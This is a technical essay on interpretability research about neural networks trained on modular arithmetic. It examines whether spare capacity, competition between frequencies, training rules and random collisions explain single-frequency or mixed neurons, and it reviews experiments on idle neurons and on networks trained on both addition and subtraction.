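| Neurons | Accuracy with ReLU | Accuracy with squaring |
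|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7% | 20% |
| 64 | 44% | 96% |
| 96 | 65% | 99.7% |
| 128 | 80% | 99.97% |
| 192 | 94% | 100% |
| 256 | 98% | 100% |
| 512 | 100% | 100% |

Every neuron in these hand-built networks is clean by construction, but the narrow networks still fail because they have too few neurons for the unwanted terms to cancel. The number of neurons that addition requires also depends on the activation function. At 192 neurons, trained ReLU networks did somewhat better than hand-built ones, presumably because training produced better phases than random choice.

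In the trained networks, neurons were less regular in the narrowest layers. Swaroop measured regularity as the share of a neuron's input weights that lie close to its typical high or low level. The average was about 0.48 with 16 neurons and 0.65 with 96, and it stayed between 0.65 and 0.70 in wider networks. A neuron can score low because it mixes frequencies or because it follows a smooth wave of one frequency, so we can't conclude from the lower scores that a shortage of neurons makes them polysemantic. Swaroop's networks with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, scored only 0.38 at a width of 256, although most of their neurons had one strongly dominant frequency. At every width, the ReLU neurons with a clearly dominant frequency had the relation between input and output phases that the addition method requires.

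McCracken and colleagues have more direct evidence of mixing. They fitted waves to the summed input of each neuron before the ReLU, using either one frequency or two. In narrower networks, some neurons had a small but visible second frequency. Such neurons became rarer as the layers got wider, and a single wave then fitted better. The spare-capacity argument predicts this trend, which counts against the idea that dense features alone limit each neuron to one frequency. But the effect was small, and neurons with a weak second frequency would still be monosemantic in Nanda's loose sense. The result is also limited to networks with one hidden layer. For later layers in deeper networks, the fits add up waves of all the frequencies found in the first layer, so a good fit there doesn't show that a neuron has only one.

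### A race between frequencies

He and colleagues explain single-frequency neurons without referring to spare capacity. Before training, a neuron's weights are random, and like any irregular curve they are a sum of waves of every frequency. He and colleagues followed each of these waves through the early part of training. Within one neuron, let α be the strength of a given frequency in the input weights and β its strength in the output weights. Let D be the misalignment, the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase. The signal for the correct answer is strongest when D = 0. While the weights are small, these quantities change approximately as follows:

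dα/dt = 2pαβ cos D
dβ/dt = pα² cos D
dD/dt = −p(4β − α²/β) sin D

A frequency gains strength when its misalignment D is small and loses strength when D is near 180°. For the starting points that He and colleagues consider, where α equals β, D shrinks over time. Because strengths multiply each other in the equations, a strong frequency grows by a larger percentage than a weak one.

A simple case shows how much difference this makes. Suppose two frequencies in the same neuron are perfectly aligned, with α = √2 β, and one starts 10% stronger. The second equation becomes dβ/dt = 2pβ², and its solution is

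β(t) = β₀ / (1 − 2pβ₀t),

where β₀ is the starting strength. When the stronger frequency has grown a hundredfold, the weaker has grown only tenfold, and the ratio between them has gone from 1.1 to 11. With ordinary exponential growth at a shared rate it would have stayed at 1.1. He and colleagues proved that if all frequencies start equally strong, the one with the smallest initial misalignment comes to dominate the neuron. The random starting weights therefore decide which frequency each neuron ends up with.

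This process is usually called "competition", which is a little misleading because no frequency in these equations slows down another or takes up room that another needs. The equations also don't include the number of neurons or anything the other neurons have learned. If they described the process completely, each neuron would end up with one frequency even in a layer with little spare capacity, as it does in a layer with plenty.

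The proof assumes squaring neurons, small starting weights and training on every possible sum. He and colleagues have good evidence that squaring is a fair stand-in for ReLU. They trained a ReLU network to add modulo 23, then swapped the activation function without retraining. Accuracy stayed at 100% with x² or |x| but fell to about 4%, roughly the level of guessing, with x or x³. A ReLU is half of x plus half of |x|, and when the phases are evenly spread, the x part cancels, leaving the |x| part, which is symmetric and much like x².

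The restriction to small weights is more serious because it limits the equations to the start of training. Later, the neurons affect one another through the loss they jointly reduce. In a narrow layer, a neuron might then lower the loss by picking up a second frequency that no other neuron supplies. That would be consistent with the faint second frequencies that McCracken and colleagues found in narrow networks, so the race and spare capacity may both contribute.

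Weight decay also matters. When He and colleagues trained a network on only 75% of the sums, its neurons still had several frequencies each when it had memorised its training examples. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies while the network learned to solve unseen sums. The number of neurons stayed the same throughout, so a wide layer alone did not guarantee clean neurons at every stage.

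The experiments of He and colleagues can't separate the race from spare capacity, because their networks always had plenty of neurons. Their ReLU network had 512 neurons for 11 frequencies, about 46 for each, and the theorem's width for that modulus is only 88. A layer of 20 neurons would be a better test. If the race produces clean neurons, each of the 20 should still end up with one frequency, even if the network gets many sums wrong. If spare capacity is the reason, many of them should carry two or more.

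## How many neurons a network trained on addition leaves unused

Swaroop's experiments suggest that a layer of 512 neurons is much wider than addition requires, but they don't show what happens to the extra neurons in a wide network. Pascal Sager and three colleagues counted them in *Grokking Can Be Steered*. Their networks add modulo 31, which gives 961 possible addition problems, and they kept 40% of these for testing. The networks take each number as a one-hot vector and have two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons. The counts below are for the first hidden layer. The standard training method combined weight decay with Adam, a common algorithm for turning errors into weight changes.

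### Counting neurons by their outgoing weights

A neuron affects the output only through the weights that lead out of it. Sager and colleagues therefore measured the length a_j of each neuron's list of outgoing weights (the square root of the sum of their squares) and calculated the layer's participation ratio,

PR = (Σ_j a_j)² / (n Σ_j a_j²),

where n is the number of neurons. The ratio is 1 if all the lengths are equal and 1/n if a single neuron has all the outgoing weight. Multiplying it by n gives the effective neuron count. If four neurons have lengths 4, 4, 2 and 0, the lengths add up to 10 and their squares to 36, so PR = 100/(4 × 36) = 0.69 and the effective count is about 2.8.

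In the addition networks, the effective count was about 154 out of 256 neurons. About 84 neurons were nearly unused, meaning that their outgoing weight vectors were less than a tenth as long as the layer's average. The effective count is lower than the remaining total of about 172 because those neurons also varied in strength.

Outgoing weights are an imperfect guide because doubling a ReLU neuron's input and halving its outgoing weights changes a_j without changing what the network does. Sager and colleagues therefore also weighted each length by the neuron's average activity. Separately, they removed neurons one at a time and recorded how much the correct answer's score changed. The participation ratio was 0.34 for the weighted lengths and 0.42 for the score changes, or about 88 and 108 neurons, so 154 is, if anything, too high.

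Some neurons become unused during grokking. After 100 epochs (passes through the training set), the networks had memorised all their training sums, and the participation ratio was still at least 0.997. By the time they solved 95% of the unseen sums, after 1,250 to 1,500 epochs, the ratio had dropped to between 0.59 and 0.67. It then stayed near 0.6, even in runs of 200,000 epochs.

The effective neuron count grows with the width of the network, so 154 is not the number of neurons that addition modulo 31 needs. Networks with 32 neurons per layer had an effective count of 30, and the count was 205 at a width of 512 and 332 at 2,048. All of these networks solved at least 96% of the unseen sums. A layer of 32 neurons is therefore nearly enough for this task, and the usual 256 are about eight times as many. The success of the narrow networks, rather than the idle neurons in the wide ones, is good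 evidence for the surplus that the spare-capacity argument assumes.

### The same method in a full layer

At each training step, the gradient measures how much a small change to each weight would change the loss. Sager and colleagues define a neuron's credit as the length of the gradient for its incoming weights. Under their standard method, some neurons received much less credit than others and ended up with small outgoing weights.

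Before Adam uses the gradients, credit equalization rescales each neuron's gradient to the layer's average length without changing its direction. In a layer of two neurons, gradients of lengths 3 and 1 would both be rescaled to length 2.

Equalization raised the effective count from 154 to 254 of 256 neurons, and no neuron was nearly unused. The two measures that account for activity or effect showed the work spread less evenly, with effective counts a little over 200. Average accuracy on unseen sums fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. This drop seems to depend on width, since networks with 2,048 neurons reached 99.8% with or without equalization, while their effective count was 332 without it and 2,046 with it. Equalization also works on a trained network. When Sager and colleagues switched it on after grokking, the participation ratio passed 0.95 within 300 epochs, and accuracy stayed above 98%.

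The spread-out networks still add by combining waves. Sager and colleagues fitted the wave formula to each network's scores on the training sums, and the fitted formula alone gave the right answer to every unseen sum, with or without equalization. The formula explained only 57% of the variation in the scores of the standard networks and 42% in the equalized ones. In the standard networks, the unexplained part differed considerably between random starting points, which makes a second, hidden method unlikely.

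Equalization did change how much the networks relied on each frequency. When only the strongest six of the 15 frequencies for addition modulo 31 were left in the input weights, the standard networks solved 86% of the unseen sums and the equalized ones solved 69%. The same algorithm can use more features in one network than in another, as the earlier comparison of architectures also suggested.

Sager and colleagues calculated how much of the strength of each neuron's input weights belongs to its strongest frequency. The average rose from 0.667 in the standard networks to 0.884 in the equalized ones. Filling the layer therefore made neurons less mixed on average, when it should have made them more mixed if idle neurons were what kept the others clean.

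The rise may have come only from equalization bringing nearly unused neurons into use, without making the others any cleaner. The standard networks in that comparison had 87 nearly unused neurons, whose input weights may never have settled on a frequency. Random weights would give a share of about 0.17. If the 87 averaged 0.25, the other 169 would have averaged about 0.88, nearly the same as in the equalized networks. Even if that explains the rise, neurons in a layer with none unused were about as clean as the neurons in use in a layer where a third were nearly unused.

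This counts against one version of the spare-capacity argument, in which clean neurons depend on idle ones. They could still depend on a generous width, because the equalized layer had eight times as many neurons as a narrow network can work with. Measuring the same share in the networks with 32 neurons would test that second version much better.

### How a neuron falls out of use

According to Sager and colleagues, a neuron stays in use when its credit is large compared with the part of its weight update that doesn't come from the gradient. In their standard networks, that part is weight decay, a term λw (with λ = 0.001) that is added to each neuron's gradient g and pulls its weights w towards zero. Adam then rescales the sum, so a neuron takes steps of roughly the same size whether the sum is large or small.

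Suppose two neurons each have incoming weights of length 1, so the decay term has length 0.001 for both. If the first neuron's gradient has length 0.01, its step mostly follows the gradient. If the second neuron's gradient has length 0.0001, its step is about as large, but almost all of it shrinks the weights. Adam therefore makes weight decay much more severe for neurons with small gradients. A neuron's gradient also depends on its outgoing weights, so it gets even smaller once those have shrunk.

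The control experiments support this account. Making each neuron's decay proportional to its credit, with the gradients unchanged, gave a participation ratio of 0.993, the same as equalization. Rescaling the gradient and the decay together, which preserves the ratio between them, left the participation ratio at 0.574. When Sager and colleagues kept the unequal amounts of credit but assigned them to random neurons at every step, the participation ratio was 0.992, so neurons drop out only if the same ones get too little credit for a long time.

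The amount of disuse on the same task varied with the training rule. AdamW, a variant of Adam, applies weight decay separately, after the rescaling. Networks trained with it had participation ratios of 0.91 to 0.93 without any equalization. Networks in which each neuron had an extra trainable multiplier that weight decay also shrank had an effective count of only about 25 neurons out of 256. The explanation is less complete for a transformer with 4,096 neurons, where a small constant in Adam's formula took the place of weight decay. Holding the ratio of credit to that constant fixed removed only about half the effect of equalization.

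The transformer that adds modulo 113 also has a nearly full layer. Sager and colleagues trained six networks of that design with AdamW and found an average participation ratio of 0.955, or about 489 of 512 neurons. Equalization didn't change the ratio. Most of the hundred or so neurons that the transformer has for each frequency are therefore in use, and any surplus consists of many neurons doing similar work.

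### Full layers with neurons to spare

To measure how much of that work was unnecessary, Sager and colleagues repeatedly pruned the neuron whose removal raised the training error least, without retraining the network, and stopped just before accuracy on unseen sums fell below 95%. All the networks below started with 256 neurons.

| Training rule | Effective neurons | Neurons kept after pruning |
|---|---|---|
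| Adam with weight decay | 152 | 70 |
| The same with credit equalization | 254 | 155 |
| AdamW | 238 | 77 |
| Adam with a shrinking multiplier per neuron | 25 | 24 |

By the effective count, the AdamW networks used nearly all their neurons, while the standard networks left 84 idle. Pruning reduced both to about the same number of neurons, so a layer can be full by this count and still have more than two-thirds of its neurons to spare.

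A calculation by He and colleagues helps explain this. In their idealised network of squaring neurons with well-spread phases, the correct answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer is proportional to the number of neurons per frequency, if each neuron keeps the same strength. Extra neurons therefore widen the lead without adding a feature. Their ReLU network for addition modulo 23, which they also trained with AdamW, fits this description, since all 512 of its neurons had nearly equal weights.

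The pruned counts can also be higher than the task requires. The equalized networks needed 155 neurons, but a layer of 32 can be trained to do the same job. The smallest circuits, with 14 to 22 neurons left after pruning, came from networks that started with 2,048 neurons, each with its own shrinking multiplier.

Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, found a similar gap between the number of neurons a network has and the number it needs, in networks with one hidden layer. They pruned addition networks of 500 to 10,000 neurons, and the number they had to keep grew more slowly than the width. Spare neurons could also be used for memorising in these networks, because 35% of the training answers were deliberately wrong. Without weight decay, a network of 500 neurons solved the unseen sums and also memorised the wrong answers. The neurons with regular waves did the adding.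 When Doshi and colleagues removed the irregular neurons first, the network lost the errors those neurons had memorised but still added correctly. Strong enough weight decay made almost all the neurons regular, and the network then did not memorise the wrong answers.

So the neurons that addition doesn't need may be idle, duplicate the work of others or store something unrelated, depending on how training goes. The network used largely separate neurons for adding and memorising, although nothing in the set-up required this.

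### Retraining an addition network on subtraction

Idle neurons could affect how a network learns something new. To test this, Sager and colleagues took networks that had learned addition and continued to train all their weights on another operation. They counted the epochs until each network solved 90% of the unseen examples.

| New operation | From a standard network | From an equalized network | From scratch |
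|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction | 640 | 1,540 | 1,410 |
| Multiplication | 1,800 | 1,940 | 1,200 |
| Addition plus 7 | 204 | 224 | 1,356 |

A network that had already learned addition learned subtraction in less than half the time it took from scratch, but only if it had idle neurons. An equalized network took about as long as one trained from scratch. The difference also appeared when both networks started from the same addition network and equalization began only after that network had grokked. Subtraction then took 608 epochs without equalization and 1,052 with it.

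To measure the idle neurons' contribution, Sager and colleagues deleted them before switching the network to subtraction. Accuracy on addition stayed at 99.6%. The deleted neurons could not start learning again, because a ReLU neuron with all its weights at zero has no gradient. Learning subtraction then took 1,204 epochs, compared with 652 when the idle neurons were kept. Equalized networks took 1,480, so the idle neurons accounted for about two-thirds of the gap between the original and equalized networks. For the reversed operation, b − a, they accounted for about half.

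The loss of nearly unused neurons can explain only part of the increase in the time needed to learn a new operation. Mild equalization left no neuron nearly unused but raised the time only to 940 epochs, and the time kept rising with stronger equalization. Sager and colleagues suggest that when a network spreads its method over more neurons, learning a new operation requires changing a larger part of that method.

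Idle neurons don't help a network learn addition plus 7, because it can keep its existing hidden neurons and relabel its outputs. Both kinds of network learned this task quickly. Subtraction uses the same waves as addition but combines them differently, which requires new hidden neurons.

Multiplication doesn't share those waves, and training on addition first made it slower to learn, with or without idle neurons. Learning it took 1,940 epochs with the idle neurons in place and 2,324 with them deleted, so they may have helped a little. But training from scratch took only 1,148 epochs in that experiment. Idle neurons evidently can't make up for unsuitable features in the rest of the network.

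In an earlier experiment, described in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) copied only the embedding from one transformer to another and kept it fixed while the rest of the new network learned from scratch. On tasks modulo 97, an embedding from addition made subtraction faster to learn but hindered multiplication. The new networks inherited no neurons, so shared features can help without idle neurons carried over from the old task.

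None of these experiments shows one layer holding two skills at once. After the switch, the networks trained only on the new operation, so training didn't reward them for preserving addition. The idle neurons made subtraction quicker to learn, but we can't tell from these results whether the layer could have held both operations, or whether its neurons would have stayed clean if it had.

### Idle neurons in language models

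The result also depends on the training rule in a network with far more to learn. Sager and colleagues trained a 30-million-parameter language model on TinyStories, a collection of short, simple stories. The model had six blocks with 1,536 neurons each.

| Training rule | Nearly unused neurons | Loss on unseen text |
|---|---|---|
| Adam with weight decay | 24% | 1.378 |
| The same, with each neuron's decay matched to its credit | 1.3% | 1.367 |
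| AdamW | 0.9% | 1.330 |

A quarter of the neurons in the first model were nearly unused, but the model probably hadn't run out of useful things to represent, because it predicted text worse than the models that used almost all their neurons. All three models had the same architecture and learned from the same text, so their idle neurons are poor evidence that the first had plenty of spare capacity and the third had none.

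Much larger models can have idle neurons too. In *Aurora*, Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026) examined Laguna-XS.2, a language model with 33 billion parameters trained with an algorithm called Muon. By their criteria, about 28% of the 8,192 neurons in its first layer were dead, and nearly all of these were dead on web text, code and mathematics alike. In another model, Rnj-1, about 1% of all neurons were dead, mostly in the early layers. Dewulf and colleagues regard these counts as preliminary because they had only the finished models and couldn't follow the neurons through training. They could do so in their own smaller models, where Muon kept giving tiny updates to neurons whose gradients were already small. A version of Muon that evened out the updates eliminated the dead neurons and lowered the loss.

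Whether an idle neuron can learn a new task depends on why it is idle. The idle neurons in the addition networks could still learn, as the switch to subtraction shows. A ReLU neuron that outputs zero for every input receives no gradient, so ordinary training can't revive it unless its inputs change. *The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (2026) describes networks trained with Adam on one task after another. Inactive neurons accumulated until they made up 68% of one layer and 51% of another, and the networks became slower to adapt to each new task. With plain gradient descent, the shares were 32% and 23%, and the networks became faster to adapt.

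The number of unused neurons can depend on the brightness of the input images. Norton (2026), in *Why Units Die in the Layer After a Frozen Random Encoder*, trained networks to play the video game Pong, with fixed random layers feeding a trainable layer of 64 ReLU neurons. Only three to six of the 64 were still active at the end. Pong's background is bright and hardly changes, so the inputs to the trainable layer were all far from zero and close together, and many neurons were off for every screen. When Norton subtracted the average screen from each image, between 59 and 63 neurons stayed active in the same game. Norton withdrew an earlier conclusion that the number of active neurons measures how complex a game is. In a second game, Breakout, the subtraction also kept more neurons active, but the scores did not clearly improve.

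## Mixed neurons in networks that have room to spare

Two results suggest that a network can mix features in its neurons even when it has room for all of them, so spare capacity may not be enough to give a network clean neurons. One result comes from a network that does addition, and the other from a toy network with up to sixteen times as many neurons as features.

### Two frequencies in every column

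A researcher posting on the forum LessWrong trained a compact network for modular addition with a bilinear layer in place of the ReLU layer. A bilinear layer computes pairs of weighted sums and multiplies the two sums in each pair, so it can compute products such as cos(wa)cos(wb) exactly. The network learned the usual method of adding by rotation, with fewer parameters. It used two frequencies, and its embedding had four columns, so it stored each number as four values.

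All four columns contained both frequencies, even though there were enough columns for each wave to have its own. Two frequencies require four waves, a sine and a cosine for each. The weights of the bilinear layer were also, oddly, all close to 1 or −1, and rounding them to exactly those values lowered the loss.

A small matrix is enough to produce this kind of mixing. Let c₁ and c₂ be the cosine waves of the two frequencies, and apply the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), divided by √2:

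m₁ = (c₁ + c₂)/√2 and m₂ = (c₁ − c₂)/√2.

Like the earlier 45-degree rotation, this mixing loses no information, and applying the same matrix again undoes it. If c₁ = 0.8 and c₂ = −0.6, the mixed values are 0.14 and 0.99, and applying the matrix again gives back 0.8 and −0.6. Mixing the two sine waves in the same way puts both frequencies in all four columns.

The researcher unmixed the trained network by applying a matrix that is its own inverse to both the embedding and the bilinear weights. The two applications cancel, so the outputs did not change. Each column then contained one frequency, and many of the bilinear weights became zero, which made them much easier to interpret.

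### Why mixing might lower the loss

The proposed cause involves cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing one answer from several. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the gap between the correct answer's score and the others grows, even when the network already chooses correctly every time. The network can therefore lower its loss by making its scores larger, unless something limits its weights.

Suppose no weight in the bilinear layer can exceed 1 in size. With pure columns, the layer can read c₁ at its original strength, using weights of 1 and 0. With mixed columns, weights of 1 and 1 give m₁ + m₂ = √2 c₁. The layer multiplies two such readings, so its products double, even though every weight is within the limit and the embedding's total squared size is unchanged. The researcher checked the effect in the other direction by adding mixing to a hand-built network with pure frequencies, and the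 loss fell.

This explanation requires a limit on each single weight. The researcher suggested weight decay, but ordinary weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, so weights of 1 and 1 incur twice the penalty of weights of 1 and 0. Shrinking both to 1/√2 removes the extra penalty but also returns the reading to c₁, so nothing is gained.

AdamW limits the size of individual weights. At each step, it moves a weight by at most roughly the learning rate, however large the gradient, and also shrinks it by the learning rate times the weight decay coefficient λ times the weight's size. If the gradient keeps pushing in one direction, the push and the shrinkage balance when the weight's size reaches 1/λ. Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved that if AdamW settles on fixed weights while training on the full data set at every step, none of them exceeds 1/λ in size. Their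 conditions also imply that any weight with a nonzero gradient is exactly at this limit. Nanda and colleagues used λ = 1 for their transformer, which makes the limit 1. The bilinear network's weights are close to 1 and −1, which suggests, but does not confirm, that it was trained with the same settings.

So the proposed cause is plausible, at least under AdamW, but the result is weak evidence about neurons. The next layer only takes weighted sums of the embedding columns and can undo any reversible mixing, so there was little reason to expect one frequency per column, with or without a shortage. A ReLU, however, acts on each neuron separately and can destroy information that a mixture would otherwise preserve, as the 45-degree rotation showed. The same incentive therefore need not produce mixed ReLU neurons.

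After unmixing, each weighted sum in the bilinear layer drew on fewer waves, so this layer, which does the network's multiplying, may have been less mixed than its input. The embedding also had exactly four columns for four waves, with none to spare, so it shows only that features can mix without a shortage of dimensions.

### Features that start on the same neuron

Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) give a stronger counterexample in *Incidental polysemanticity*. They trained a network to copy n features through a layer of m neurons, with m at least as large as n. Each input had only one active feature. The network used the same weights to write a feature into the layer and to read it back, and applied a ReLU only to the outputs. A penalty on the neurons' total activity encouraged the network to store each feature on as few neurons as possible.

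Each feature starts with small random weights to all the neurons. Let w be the list of weights for one feature, |w|² the sum of their squares, and μ the strength of the penalty. Leaving out a constant factor and the influence of other features, a positive weight w_k changes at the rate

dw_k/dt = (1 − |w|²)w_k − μ.

The first term is larger for larger weights, while the penalty is the same for all of them. If 1 − |w|² = 0.1 and μ = 0.02, weights above 0.2 grow and weights below it shrink. As |w|² approaches 1, this threshold rises and more weights shrink to zero, until only one is left, usually the one that was largest at the start. Which neuron stores the feature therefore depends on chance.

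Nothing in this process prevents two features from ending up on the same neuron. For any pair of features, the chance that their largest starting weights lead to the same neuron is 1/m. There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of collisions is

n(n − 1)/(2m), or about n²/(2m).

The outcome depends on the signs of the two weights. If both are positive, each feature causes a false reading of the other, and training pushes at least one of them off the neuron. If one weight is 1 and the other is −1, the neuron stores the difference between the two features, as in the earlier one-dimensional example, and the ReLU at each output removes the false readings. The loss is then exactly what it would be with separate neurons, so training doesn't push the features apart. Half the collisions should be harmless in this way, which gives about n²/(4m) polysemantic neurons.

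For 256 features there are 32,640 pairs, and the formulas give these numbers:

| Neurons | Expected collisions | Expected polysemantic neurons | Share of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 127.5 | 64 | 25% |
| 1,024 | 32 | 16 | 1.6% |
| 4,096 | 8 | 4 | 0.1% |

Lecomte and colleagues trained networks with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. As predicted, the number of polysemantic neurons fell as the layers got wider, and the factor of one quarter was fairly accurate. Even a layer with four times as many neurons as features had some mixed neurons. The layer would need 32,640 neurons, or more than 127 per feature, to reduce the expected number of collisions to one.

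### How far the collision result carries over

The experiment refutes the claim that having more neurons than features guarantees clean neurons. It's less clear how often mixed neurons appear in other networks with room to spare, because the set-up makes harmless collisions more likely in several ways.

First, no two features are ever active together, and this kind of sharing causes errors only when they are. One reader of the post predicted in a comment that mixing would fall sharply, perhaps to nothing, if features often occurred together. Lecomte and colleagues agreed that the result depends on this assumption, but they considered it fairly realistic because most unrelated features rarely coincide. The assumption is not realistic for modular addition, where all the waves are active on practically every input.

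The penalty on activity matters too, because without it the layer would have no preferred axes, and mixed neurons would mean as little as mixed embedding columns. Lecomte and colleagues say such penalties aren't common in practice. However, *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, a workshop paper on the same phenomenon, reports that noise in the neurons can also cause the mixing, so this penalty isn't essential.

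A more serious problem is that the hidden neurons have no ReLU of their own. A ReLU neuron can't have an activity of −1, so two features couldn't share it by using opposite signs. Lecomte and colleagues suggest that features might share a neuron harmlessly for other reasons, such as occurring in different contexts that a later layer can tell apart, but their experiment doesn't test this.

### Mixed ReLU neurons with the same loss

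An earlier experiment did use ReLU neurons and let features occur together. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 features, about eight of which were active on each input. They called a neuron monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when they activated the features one at a time.

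The number of monosemantic neurons depended on the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. At the highest rate Jermyn and colleagues tried in this comparison, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons that came close. At low learning rates, many neurons responded to a large share of the features. Yet all these networks reached the same loss. The researchers could also steer training towards monosemantic neurons by starting each neuron with a negative bias, a constant added to its input, which kept it off at first.

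On a second task, computing absolute values, the networks with more monosemantic neurons had lower losses. Training at a low learning rate still produced the more mixed networks, so it sometimes led to a solution that was both worse and harder to interpret. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* suggests why training might not correct such a mixture. If two sparse features rarely occur together, separating them seldom improves an answer, and random variation in the training steps may outweigh that small benefit.

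These networks had neurons to spare, but a fixed random matrix compressed their 512 features into 64 dimensions before they reached the neurons, which then had to disentangle overlapping inputs. This compression caused some of the mixing. Even the networks with the least mixing kept 65 highly polysemantic neurons, one more than the number of input dimensions. With 32 dimensions there were 33, and with 128 there were 130. Jermyn and colleagues worked out that these neurons help the network adjust for its uncertainty about which features are present. The compression doesn't explain why the learning rate had such a large effect, since the compression was the same at every rate.

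### What a defender of the argument can reply

More width did help in both experiments. In the copying network of Lecomte and colleagues, doubling the number of neurons halves the expected number of mixed ones and cuts their share of the layer to a quarter. Jermyn and colleagues found more monosemantic neurons in wider layers, although the monosemantic share was highest with one neuron per feature. They tentatively regarded polysemanticity as a way of coping with too few neurons, even though their networks could be polysemantic with twice as many neurons as features.

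A defender could therefore say the argument requires more spare capacity. Slightly more neurons than features isn't enough, but many more than n²/2 neurons, where n is the number of features, might be. A one-skill network can easily meet that standard. Five frequencies in 512 neurons give an expected 0.02 collisions, and even all 56 frequencies available modulo 113 give only 3. A network with 10,000 features would need about 50 million neurons to reduce the expected number of collisions to one.

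Trained addition networks seem to support this reply. The transformer had 433 single-frequency neurons, and each of the 512 neurons that He and colleagues studied also followed a single frequency. He and colleagues say that their findings hold for other moduli if the layer is wide enough. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) reports that training on a generalised form of modular addition also leaves one frequency in each neuron.

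But the collision formula assumes that each feature needs only one neuron, whereas each frequency in the transformer has about 87. If each of the five frequencies had been assigned at random to as many neurons as Nanda and colleagues found for it, only about 210 of the 512 neurons would have exactly one frequency, and about 100 would have two or more. In fact, 433 neurons had one dominant frequency, so something other than width alone must have kept the frequencies on mostly separate neurons.

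Competition between frequencies is a plausible explanation. In the copying network, each feature's weights compete across neurons, so two features can end up in the same neuron. In the addition networks, the frequencies compete within each neuron, so a neuron normally ends up with only one frequency, though two neurons can share the same one. Clean neurons in an addition network are therefore weak evidence that a wide layer would keep other kinds of features in separate neurons.

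Some sharing may also be unrelated to shortage or chance. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Spectral Superposition* that a network may store related features in the same few dimensions because their arrangement is useful. The days of the week, for example, form a cycle, and placing them around a circle preserves their order. Extra width wouldn't necessarily remove this overlap, and it isn't clear that removing it would be desirable.

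A shortage of neurons is only one of several causes of mixing, so ample width makes clean neurons more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Lecomte and colleagues present accidental mixing as an addition to the shortage explanation. Varying the width could help to tell the two apart. Mixing caused purely by a shortage should disappear once the layer has enough neurons for its features, while accidental mixing should continue past that point and fade gradually. Lecomte and colleagues also suggest copying a mixed neuron, halving the outgoing weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their incoming weights and training further, in the hope that each copy ends up with one of the two features. This might work without a much wider layer.

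## Addition and subtraction in one network

The easiest second skill to give an addition network is subtraction, because both operations use the same four products of waves and differ only in their signs:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
cos(w(a − b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) + sin(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
sin(w(a − b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) − cos(wa)sin(wb)

Modulo 79, the sum of 50 and 40 is 11 and their difference is 10. At frequency 28, 50 is at 57/79 of a turn and 40 is at 14/79. The two products in the cosine formulas are −0.08 and −0.88, and the two in the sine formulas are −0.43 and −0.16. For addition, the formulas combine these products into a cosine of 0.80 and a sine of −0.59, which is the point at 71/79 of a turn, the position of 11. For subtraction, they combine the same products into a cosine of −0.96 and a sine of −0.27, which is the point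 at 43/79, the position of 10.

Subtraction therefore needs no new waves and no new products. An addition network even produces difference waves without needing them. Adding the two cosine formulas gives

2cos(wa)cos(wb) = cos(w(a + b)) + cos(w(a − b)),

so a neuron that multiplies two cosines produces a wave for the sum and a wave for the difference together. In a network that only adds, the difference wave is one of the unwanted terms that have to cancel.

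If addition and subtraction share one set of outputs, the same neuron activity always gives the same answer, so the activity has to depend on the operator. One solution is to treat a − b as a + (−b). Since cos(−wb) = cos(wb) and sin(−wb) = −sin(wb), the network only has to flip the sign of sin(wb) before it reaches the neurons, which can then add as usual.

Attention could flip the sign of sin(wb), with one head supplying sin(wb) for addition and another supplying −sin(wb) for subtraction. Each head divides a fixed total of attention among the positions in the input, so a head that gives nearly all of it to the other operator's sign would pass on almost nothing about the numbers. Alternatively, the network could use a separate group of neurons for each operator, which would take about twice as many neurons. It would need neither solution if it had separate outputs for the sum and the difference,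 as Nanda suggested in Problem 3.11, because both outputs could use the same neurons.

Since the extra demand is so small, this pair of skills is only a mild test of the spare-capacity argument.

### A transformer trained on both operations modulo 79

A researcher posting on LessWrong ran an experiment close to the one Nanda had proposed. The researcher first replicated the addition transformer modulo 113, then trained the same design on both "a + b =" and "a − b =". Adding subtraction doubles the number of possible inputs, so the researcher lowered the modulus to 79 to keep the total about the same. The researcher trained each version from three random starting points, and all six networks grokked.

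| | Addition only | Addition and subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Modulus | 113 | 79 |
| Possible questions | 12,769 | 12,482 |
| Epochs to memorise the training set | about 200 | about 300 |
| Epochs to solve nearly all unseen questions | about 12,000 | about 18,000 |

The network with two skills took 50% longer to generalise than the one trained on addition alone. In some runs, its loss on unseen questions stayed well above its training loss, despite accuracy above 99%. The second operation may have caused the delay, but the comparison can't establish this because the modulus also changed and each operation had only about half as many training examples as addition had on its own. Training a network on addition alone modulo 79 would have helped separate these causes.

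In a control run without the operator in the input, the network reached about 86% accuracy on its training examples and never grokked. That accuracy is close to the highest possible without the operator. If the training set was a random 30% of the questions, as in the original experiment, about 30% of the training questions also appeared in the set with the same numbers and the other operator. The two questions in each such pair have identical inputs, so the network can get only one of them right, which limits its accuracy to about 85% on average.

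To see which frequencies each operation used, the researcher measured how strongly the answer scores followed cos(w(a + b − c)) for addition and cos(w(a − b − c)) for subtraction. Addition relied mainly on frequency 28. For subtraction, frequency 8 was the strongest, but every frequency was weak. The researcher suggested that the two operations might use different pathways.

That is possible, but weak waves are odd in a network that answers nearly every question correctly. Either the scores were generally smaller for subtraction, or the formula leaves out part of how the network subtracts. The formulas also give no reason to prefer different frequencies for the two operations, since both could use the same one.

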